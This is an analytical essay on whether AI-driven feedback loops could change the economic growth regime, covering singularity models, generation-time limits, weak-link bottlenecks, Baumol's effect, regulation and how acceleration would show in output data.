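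This is a strong objection to treating copies of a limited system as extra population. In the usual equation, returns can diminish gradually, but if λ is above zero, some number of extra researchers would always double the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, there may be no such number. The objection is weaker against Davidson's original case, in which AI can do everything human researchers can. Better systems may also solve harder problems, so the results for one generation of agents don't show where the next will stop making progress.

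AI is already adding to research labour in the way the feedback requires, although people remain part of the loop. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The evaluation group METR (2026) calculated the implied change in their total research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard formula gives about 2.8 times the earlier output, and every model METR tried gave more than double. These figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. The true gain is smaller if AI writes longer or less useful code, but METR also left out any help AI may have given with work other than coding.

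AI also differs from population in ways that strengthen the feedback. Software is nonrival, so a skill that one system has learned can be copied to every other system, whereas each child has to learn to read separately. AI systems use electricity and wear out chips, but unlike a Malthusian population, they don't need to consume most of what they produce. The rest can go to more AI or to human consumption, so average income could rise steeply while the feedback operates.

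Higher average income needn't mean higher wages. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation, because output grows enormously while workers receive a much smaller share of it. The outcome depends partly on natural resources. If people and machines compete for a limited supply of land and energy, more AI labour could make human labour less valuable, much as population growth did in crowded farming economies.

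### Whether investment in AI could fall as birth rates did

The new feedback could weaken as the old one did, because people choose how much to invest, just as they choose how many children to have. In the Y = A·K economy with A at 1.4 and d at 5%, saving a quarter of output gives 30% growth. If people saved only 5% of output, growth would be 2%.

Erdil and Besiroglu think saving could rise or fall. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. But AI could make investment more profitable and shift wealth to people who already save a large share of their income. The balance between these effects could change as the economy grew, and historical saving rates are a poor guide to what people would do if their incomes doubled every few years.

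A one-time fall in the saving rate would slow growth at once, but growth would then rise as technology improved. To prevent this acceleration in the Y = A·K model, the saving rate would have to halve each time technology doubled. The fall in births did more than prevent acceleration, because higher income eventually reduced population growth.

The motives for building AI also differ from those for having children. Owners of AI don't face the rising cost of parents' time, which is one of Kremer's reasons for falling birth rates, and they have a reason to buy more systems as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and run. Investment could still fall if people lost interest in getting richer, but everyone would have to lose interest at about the same time. Davidson similarly argues that even if some people prefer to deal with human workers, a single group without that preference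 could grow explosively and eventually account for most of the world economy. A few families that wanted many children could also outgrow everyone else, but that would take generations, and their children might choose to have fewer.

A government could hold investment down through taxes or limits on computing power, even if private investors wanted to invest more. It would need other countries that could build AI to cooperate, since one that kept investing would grow faster than the rest. The demographic transition required no such coordination, because parents in one country had little reason to have more children when parents elsewhere did.

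## How fast an AI-driven feedback could run

The returns to research and the willingness to invest determine whether an AI-driven feedback accelerates. Its speed also depends on the generation time, because each AI system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help develop the next. Ord takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

A new regime could take four forms, depending on the generation time and the gain from each trip around the feedback loop. The table gives an example of each form.

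| Form | Gain from each trip | Time for each trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rise in level | 100%, 50%, 25%, … | 1 year | The level approaches 4.8 times its starting value |
| Steady growth at a higher rate | 10% | Falls from 1 year to 3 months and stays there | Growth rises from 10% to 46% a year |
| Super-exponential growth without a singularity | 10%, 20%, 30%, … | 1 year | Growth keeps rising, but the level is always finite |
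| Hyperbolic growth | 100% | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | Infinite after 4 years |

In these examples, the growing quantity, A, can stand for AI's abilities or for the amount of research AI can do. GWP need not follow the same growth pattern as A.

### Why the usual equation ends in a singularity

Most models of the feedback use the growth equation with B above 0, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time, however slowly the doubling times shrink. With B at 0.01, each doubling takes 99.3% as long as the last, so if the first takes one year, infinitely many would take about 145 years. Moravec (2003) shows in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that lowering the exponent delays the singularity but never removes it.

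This result depends on using powers. In Ord's logarithmic case, the equation is dA/dt = A·log A. Suppose A grows by 1% a year when it equals 2. It then takes 48 years to reach 4, another 48 to reach 16 and another 48 to reach 256. Because A is squared every 48 years, it soon becomes enormous, but it stays finite. If the growth rate had instead risen in proportion to A, the singularity would have come after 100 years.

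This equation could describe AI research if each system became slightly more productive as the number of other systems grew. Ray Kurzweil favours it in the *Singularity Is Near* appendix, partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That reason is weak, because repeated squaring also passes any physical limit fairly soon. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the equation. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and Ord accepts that even mild diminishing returns could slow growth below this path. Ord would treat the equation as little more than a curiosity if each trip around the feedback loop didn't take time.

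### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

Roodman's simulation with steps of finite length never reached infinity. Ord shows that the same is true of any feedback loop in which the gain arrives only at the end of each cycle and the cycles don't get shorter.

Suppose A starts at 1 and follows the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in generations. A reaches infinity after one generation. If the loop instead adds A² at the end of each generation, A is only 2 after the first, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four. With a fixed generation time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are, because a finite number of generations that each add a finite amount can't produce infinity.

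Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity, both necessary. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips around the feedback loop fit in before some date. The gains must add up to infinity, though they don't have to grow from one trip to the next. Larger gains help to bring about a singularity only if they also shorten later trips, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that they may not.

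Close to the theorem's boundary, nobody could measure the difference between a process that reaches a singularity and one that never does. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, so that the first takes a year and the second half a year, the first million trips take 14.4 years and there is never a singularity. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the first million take 13.5 years and the singularity comes after about a century. The theorem is much more useful for the more likely case, in which the generation time stops shrinking.

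### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

Ord illustrates a shrinking generation time with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the example, AI systems run on computers and do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total.

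The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), combines human and AI researchers and includes the cost of computers, which at first halves every four years. The time to infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget initially buys as much AI research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, the time is under five years. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but still thought it very likely that growth would be at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

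In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how much the result depends on the link between knowledge and computer speed. If computers do the research, knowledge grows only exponentially when their speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity when their speed rises with the square of knowledge.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and all later ones take 3 months. At the end of year four, when the original example reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The next table shows how the result depends on this minimum.

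| Shortest possible trip | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 10 years | Growth per year at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 512 times | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 540 million times | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3 × 10²³ times | 4,096-fold |
| No floor | Infinite | – | – |

The three-month floor changes nothing for the first three and three-quarter years, when the first four doublings happen. In the original example, all the remaining doublings happen in the next three months. With the floor, growth instead stays at 16-fold a year. Growth would keep accelerating if each trip also produced a larger percentage gain than the last, but there would still be no singularity.

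Ord considers it plausible that progress in AI would be exponential while people do the research, and that its growth rate would then rise as automation shortens the feedback loop. The rate would level off much higher once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally fall as AI approaches a limit on its abilities.

### Which loops could get shorter

The feedback loops that matter for growth differ greatly in how long they take. The table shows how large the gain from each pass through a loop would have to be for growth to reach 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

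| Loop | Illustrative time for one trip | Gain needed per trip for 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human generation | 25 years | 700-fold |
| Chip factory | 3 years | 2.2-fold |
| Training a new model | 3 months | 7% |
| Software change | 1 week | 0.5% |

People can't become parents much younger, so the old feedback could speed up only if more children survived in each generation. The population curve that von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 required the number of people to double in about eight years from 2010, which is less time than a child takes to grow up. The old feedback differs greatly from an AI-driven one in this respect, because a loop through human families could never have produced explosive growth, whereas the other loops in the table could do so with fairly ordinary gains.

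AI and robots could speed up much of the planning and construction of a chip factory. Other steps would be harder to shorten. Concrete has to set, heavy equipment has to be delivered and adjusted, and each chip goes through hundreds of production steps in a fixed order. Developing new chip technology takes even longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades.

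Training has more room to speed up, because developers can use more chips at once or find methods that need less computation. But training is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last, so adding chips helps only up to a point.

AI can write a software change in minutes, but testing whether it helps may take days or weeks of experiments. Ord notes that some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the instructions and tools that surround its own model. He expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Very short loops therefore determine the overall speed only briefly, unless they can keep finding gains without help from slower ones.

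Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, and predicts that AI will automate software first and chip production last. AI's abilities could therefore accelerate well before the production of physical goods does. A two-week doubling time for the whole economy, like the one Hanson forecasts, would be much harder to reach. If a cycle of physical production took three months, output would have to grow about 90-fold per cycle to keep that pace.

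### The case for continuous models

Researchers who model the feedback as a continuous process know that training takes time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, assumes that training a leading model takes about three months and that one to two years pass between models. It argues that retraining would slow acceleration but not stop it, because developers can use a gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time.

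Davidson estimates that without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling is used to shorten training runs. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer. This estimate assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over research, and that developers can spread training over enough chips.

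The delay is much longer if AI takes over all the research suddenly, when training still takes 100 days. In one of Davidson's simulations, efficiency reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day training runs reduces the 16 months to 10. These results help estimate how much retraining would slow progress, but they don't refute Ord, because the simulation updates the AI continuously and so sets no minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop.

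Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a minimum delay to the research equation by making research labour depend on what AI could do a fixed time earlier. They prove that any such delay, however short, removes the singularity. Their example sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes feedback stronger than the chess data suggest, and starts with efficiency doubling about every four and a half months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after 17 months. The next table compares this with the path their equation gives for a three-month delay.

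| Time since the start | A without a delay | A with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26 | 5 |
| 17 months | Infinite | about 10 |
| 36 months | – | several thousand |

The logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A is squared in that time. The delay changes the growth from hyperbolic to double-exponential, as when A increases at a rate proportional to A·log A.

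Li and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't apply if some improvements feed back instantly. Davidson's note gives possible examples, such as ways to run existing models more efficiently without training new ones. These could make progress much faster than if every improvement had to wait for training. But installing and testing a software change still takes time, so Ord's argument rules out a singularity unless that time can shrink towards zero.

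The choice between continuous and discrete models matters less when each trip around the feedback loop adds little. The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues would fit about 24 three-month trips. A three-month delay could have little effect in the early years and a large one near the end. The curve would not have to reach infinity for GWP growth to pass 30% a year, since a modest gain from each short trip would be enough.

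### How much growth a finite limit allows

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better software could improve AI by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 trillion) before reaching its limits, and that better chip technology could add about 6 more. The software gain alone is about 43 doublings, which would take between 13 and 14 years in Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor. In comments on Forethought's work, Davidson calls such estimates "especially speculative", and they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Ord gives reasons why progress might stop much earlier, including the limits of current algorithms and a lack of training data on some subjects.

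A far lower limit could still matter a great deal for the economy. Suppose AI raises the world's research labour 1,000-fold at once and then stops improving, while people continue to produce the goods. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology had been improving by 1% a year, after ten years it would be more than six times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That multiple would eventually reach ten, and technology's growth rate would return to 1%. The new regime would be a one-off rise in the level of technology, even though AI's abilities had grown super-exponentially before reaching their limit. If AI could also produce the goods, faster growth could continue after AI stopped improving, as in the Y = A·K economy.

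Some measures of AI can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. Its share of correct answers on that kind of task has then reached 100%, but it may still be poor at other tasks. The choice of measure also affects whether growth looks super-exponential. Chess programs have improved by a roughly constant amount per year on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

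## What could keep growth from accelerating

AI can improve very quickly without the economy growing as quickly. Most products need several kinds of work, and a shortage of one kind limits output even when the others are plentiful. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. Such shortages are the main economic objection to the fourth premise, which is that no remaining scarcity would keep growth near its present rate.

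### How a few tasks can limit total output

Suppose that production combines tasks AI can do with tasks only people can do. Call their outputs M and H, and let w be the weight on the human tasks, which is also their share of spending at the start. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, total output Y follows from

1/Y = w/H + (1 − w)/M

All inputs and total output start at 1. If w is one half, doubling M raises total output to 1.33, and multiplying M by 100 raises it to 1.98. Even if M becomes infinite, total output only reaches 2. If w is one tenth, the limit is 10.

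Jones and Tonetti derive a limit on how much output can rise when some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts and the rest stay fixed. For any elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output can grow by a factor of at most (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)), where w is the fixed tasks' initial share of output. A lower σ makes the limit tighter, and they set it at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited amounts of everything software now does would raise output by less than 1%. They put all cognitive work at a third of output, and unlimited amounts of that would raise output by 18%.

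In this calculation, the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that workers and other inputs freed by automation move to those tasks. If a tenth of the work is left, ten times as many people can do it, so H also rises tenfold and the total gain is 100-fold.

| Weight left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move |
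|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| One quarter | 1.8-fold | 4-fold | 25-fold | 16-fold |
| One tenth | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 215-fold | 100-fold |

The last column assumes that a former accountant is as useful in a nursing home as the people already working there, an assumption that gets more reasonable the longer people have to retrain. The other columns assume that displaced workers add nothing anywhere else.

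The elasticity matters even more, and economists have measured it only indirectly. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between machines and labour, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because part of the substitution economists observe comes from automating more tasks. This is a good reason to use a low value when the set of automated tasks is fixed, but AI would keep enlarging that set.

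### Why spending moves to whatever stays scarce

As automated products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Economists call this Baumol's effect. In the example with w and σ both at 0.5, the shares change as follows.

| Output of the automated tasks | Total output | Share of spending on the automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
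| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |

Further progress in a task adds more to total growth when the task accounts for a larger share of spending. If the output of the automated tasks grows by 30% a year and the output of the rest stays constant, the whole economy grows by 13% in the first year but only 2% in the tenth, because the automated tasks' share of spending falls.

*On not feeling the AGI* quotes a farming example from the economist Benjamin Jones's review of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Even such an enormous gain in productivity adds little to GDP, because corn is now far cheaper than it was.

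Computers are a more recent case. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that the elasticity is below 1, because if it were above 1, spending should have shifted towards computers as they got cheaper.

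### What happens if the remaining share shrinks

The doubling and the tenfold gain both assume that AI stops taking over tasks. Suppose instead that it takes over tasks worth one percentage point of the total weight each year, produces unlimited output in those tasks, and leaves the freed workers idle. With σ at 0.5, output grows by 2% in the year when the human share falls from 50% to 49%, by 11% when it falls from 10% to 9%, and by 33% when it falls from 4% to 3%.

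Steady automation can therefore make growth accelerate, with most of the acceleration near the end. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue against the claim that slow automation would prevent explosive growth, because the last tasks to be automated are also the last bottlenecks. But if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year, growth stays constant. In this example, halving the human share of the work every ten years would give growth of 7% a year.

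Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, as in the models of full automation. If people always do 5% of tasks, unlimited output of the other 95% multiplies total output by 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the third outcome, the share of tasks people do keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it, and growth may or may not explode.

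With parameters based on the whole US business sector, this third case leads to growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes more than a century to get near it. Their formula for the long-run rate is

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between output, ideas and automation. They estimate Φ at 0.95 and set n at 1%. The result is extremely sensitive to both numbers. With Φ at 0.9 the long-run rate is 9%, and above 1 growth explodes. With Φ at 0.95 but a constant population, growth eventually fades to nothing. Since the United Nations expects population to peak this century, 19% is not a sound forecast, but it does show that weak links can coexist with very fast growth in the long run.

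### Why electricity and computers left growth at 2%

Electricity, engines and computers all took over work that people used to do, yet frontier growth stayed near 2% a year. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that growth in the United States slumped after the 1960s, although an economist at the end of that decade could reasonably have predicted that growth would double. More people were going to university at the time, and engineers were using computers to design better computers.

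On one view, AI will probably affect growth as earlier automation did. New machines make some things cheap, spending moves elsewhere, and growth continues as before. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this argument for technologies in general, but think it very unlikely to hold for AI that can replace workers across the economy, because no earlier technology allowed labour itself to be accumulated like capital.

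Conversable Economist raises the other reading, that the United States needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. Jones and Tonetti's accounting supports this. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year.

If growth depends on how fast machines take over new tasks, faster automation should raise it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3 and workers moving to the remaining tasks, that decline alone would raise output per worker by about 2.5% a year, close to the actual rate. By the same formula, growth of 30% a year would require the human share to halve about every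 four years, with machines improving fast enough to keep up.

These task shares are weak evidence, however, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% is therefore much less certain than it looks, but the second reading is still more plausible than the first because many things were slowing growth, including harder research and slower population growth.

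In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have in the business sector as a whole, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is 9.6% in 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth for 2040 from another version of the computer-industry scenario, but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier. That scenario is also a large break with the past, so the disagreement is mainly about when growth will accelerate.

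### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth soon

Economists who accept that AI will be very capable can still expect modest growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey of economists and AI experts. Asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, respondents predicted annual US growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in their forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly traces the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

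Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They advise thinking first about the level of output. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6%. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but our sense of what is plausible comes from a century of 2% growth, so we can't use it to judge whether the regime will change.

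One argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold, starting with fast automation across the whole economy. The slow spread of electricity gives some reason to doubt that first assumption. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports an argument by Imas and co-authors that the timing of AI's economic impact may depend on when AI can coordinate work within firms, as well as on when it can do individual tasks.

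Automation may not have to be complete for growth to accelerate, but it would have to come much faster than electrification did. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can pass 20% a year when AI does 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it does about 50% to 70%. The model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 only in an extreme scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

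Baumol's effect bears on the second assumption, that people keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, such as care or teaching that people want from another person, as possible limits on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a case they consider pessimistic, in which a quarter of tasks always need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. Output still rises eightfold, which is about 15% a year if it takes 15 years.

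However, the eightfold gain depends on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. If they don't, output only doubles. Over 15 years, that is growth of 4.7% a year, which is within Moll and Imas's baseline. Which forecast is right could therefore depend on how quickly people can change jobs, even if both sides agree on what AI can do.

The third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and that firms invest to produce it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Those workers would have less to spend. But every sale is income for somebody, so demand falls short only if the owners of AI neither spend nor invest what they earn. A slump of a few years seems quite possible. Weak demand could hold growth down for 15 years only if governments also did not tax and spend some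 of that income.

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of what AI produces. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate of $100 billion a year in extra costs, or roughly a tenth of a percent of world output. Ordinary damage would have to be vastly larger to matter. In the Y = A·K economy, attacks would have to destroy an additional fifth of all machines every year to cut growth from 30% to 10%.

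A rare attack on something essential is a more serious possibility, and an estimate of average yearly costs is a poor measure of this danger. Jones points out that weak links may bring AI's risks forward even as they delay its benefits, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. With an elasticity of 0.5, an attack that removed 90% of an input with a tenth of the weight would lower total output by almost half.

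The last assumption is that AI will automate research and thereby cause explosive technological growth. The main obstacle is slow experiments, such as drug trials. EconoTimes reports scenarios in which AI does all the nonphysical work of research. In these scenarios, scientific output only doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between physical and nonphysical work, we would expect these gains if physical work had a weight of 1/2 in the first group of fields and 1/15 in the second.

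Fast research in a few fields won't necessarily raise productivity across the whole economy at the same pace. But the fifth assumption may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30% growth without any technical progress if AI workers are cheap enough. They therefore think research getting harder is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own.

Requiring several assumptions to hold at once can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of holding, would all hold about a third of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles to faster growth are correlated, because AI good enough to overcome one would probably help with the others. Even so, Moll and Imas have a strong case for the fifteen years they consider, which is little time for firms to reorganise, workers to retrain and builders to supply the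 physical equipment.

### Land, energy and the speed of construction

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight reaching the Earth supplies about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that the world economy has room to grow at least 100-fold, and that physical inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

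Limits on land and energy allow explosive growth, but not for long. If land and energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, buildings would cover all habitable land in 16 years and energy use would match all the sunlight in 27. Serious damage to farms, forests and the climate would come much sooner. Growth could continue beyond that only if each unit of output needed less and less land and energy.

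Resource limits are also a problem for conventional growth forecasts, though they would take effect later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who notes that a century of growth at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times as large, and that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to support this.

The time needed for construction is a better reason to expect slow growth at first. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) lists energy and grid capacity among the obstacles that could delay AI's spread. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. They argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak, and that AI would help with the building. But China was adopting technology already developed elsewhere and could buy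 machines and materials from a much larger world economy, whereas the world as a whole has no outside economy to buy from.

They also roughly estimate how often a completely new bottleneck appears. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, and the economy has met one serious bottleneck in that time, when population stopped responding to output. This implies a 40% chance of meeting another before growth rises tenfold again. They settle on a lower probability because no particular input looks scarce enough. A single past case is weak evidence, but the 40% is a useful reminder that the next bottleneck may be something nobody has listed.

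### Whether governments could hold growth down

Governments could limit the largest training runs, ban AI from some kinds of work or use copyright law to restrict training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think large training runs would be fairly easy to monitor for a while, because they need so much hardware. But as software gets more efficient, developers could train the same system with less computing power, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

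Regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but one view is that it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On this view, it would probably be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but didn't stop it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. A historical example is England, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed the bans.

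The English case is weaker evidence than it seems, because England wanted to keep its technology from foreigners who were eager to use it, whereas the question about AI is whether governments would restrict its use at home. Rules for particular jobs could also have a large effect without any global agreement. If a country required people to do tasks with a tenth of the weight in production, and displaced workers couldn't move into those tasks, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 would limit the country's total gain in output to tenfold. Other countries could still grow faster, which would put pressure on it to change the rules.

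### Delays and permanent limits

An obstacle that weakens as AI improves or output rises would only delay a new growth regime. Slow adoption, power shortages and retraining are examples. To prevent a new regime, an obstacle has to last, and what it makes scarce must have no substitute. The table gives Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict on whether some of these obstacles would block explosive growth. It also lists what would make each one permanent.

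| Obstacle | Their verdict | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation | Unlikely to block it | Some essential tasks stay beyond machines |
| Unreliable AI that people must supervise | Unlikely | AI can never take over the supervision |
| Land, energy and other physical inputs | Unlikely | Efficiency stops improving and no substitutes appear |
| Regulation | Unlikely | Every country able to build advanced AI keeps restricting it |
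| Demand for work by people | Very unlikely | People keep the preference however rich they get |

A long enough delay can rule out explosive growth without reducing the eventual gain. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of an economy that grows 10,000-fold over 80 years. Its growth would average 12% a year, well below their 30% threshold for explosive growth but still a new regime by any historical standard.

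They draw different conclusions from the same numbers. When they discuss unreliable AI, they say that leaving a quarter of tasks to people, with an elasticity of about one third, could plausibly block explosive growth. When they discuss demand for human work, they say the eightfold gain implied by those numbers could produce explosive growth within a decade. Both statements can be true, because the growth rate depends on how long the gain takes. An eightfold gain averages 30% a year over eight years and 11% over twenty.

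No one has tested these models at such high growth rates. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculates that a decade of 20% growth would bring about 90 years of ordinary progress, and doubts that growth models can be extended that far. Economists leave out of their models whatever hasn't mattered at 2% growth, and some of it could matter a great deal at 20%. This weakens confident forecasts of explosive growth and, equally, the claim that weak links would keep growth slow, because that claim comes from the same kind of model.

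## How a change of regime would show in the figures

New data will probably do more than new models to settle whether AI changes the growth regime, but total output is a poor measure to check first. The growth of farming, and later of English productivity, took centuries or longer to show up in world output.

### A fast sector in a slow economy

Suppose that AI and everything it produces make up 1% of output and grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by size. At first that is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.5%. After six years, the fast-growing part is 9% of the economy and total growth is 6.5%. After ten years, it is 32% of the economy and total growth is 17.5%.

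This assumes that the sector's prices keep pace with other prices. They would probably fall, as computer prices did, which would give the sector less weight in total growth. The table shows total growth if the sector's output still grows by 50% a year but its prices fall relative to other prices.

| Years from the start | Prices keep pace | Prices fall 20% a year | Prices fall 32% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
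| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 48% | 11.9% | 2.5% |

In the last column, spending on the sector grows no faster than spending on everything else. The sector's output rises almost 58-fold in ten years, but total growth doesn't change.

US growth often moves by a percentage point for unrelated reasons, so GDP would be little help for the first three years, even if the sector's prices kept pace with other prices. The sector's share of spending would be a better guide. That share would triple from 1% in three years if prices kept pace, but would stay at 1% if they fell by 32% a year.

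### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for early signs of a regime change in US data. In his model, machines improve steadily, and the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. Growth in output per person fades if the elasticity is below 1, but rises without limit if it is above 1, with capital's share of income rising towards 100%.

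Capital's share matters because it determines how much better machines add to output. As long as the stock of machines grows as fast as output, the growth rate is

n + c·g/(1 − c)

where n is growth in labour, g is the rate at which machines improve and c is capital's share of income. With constant labour and machines that improve by 3% a year, growth is 2% when capital's share is 40%, and 12% when it is 80%.

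Nordhaus also simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share reached about 80%. Extending recent trends to that level gave the dates in the table.

| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus's finding | Date of 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between machines and labour is above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | – |
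| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Around 2100 |
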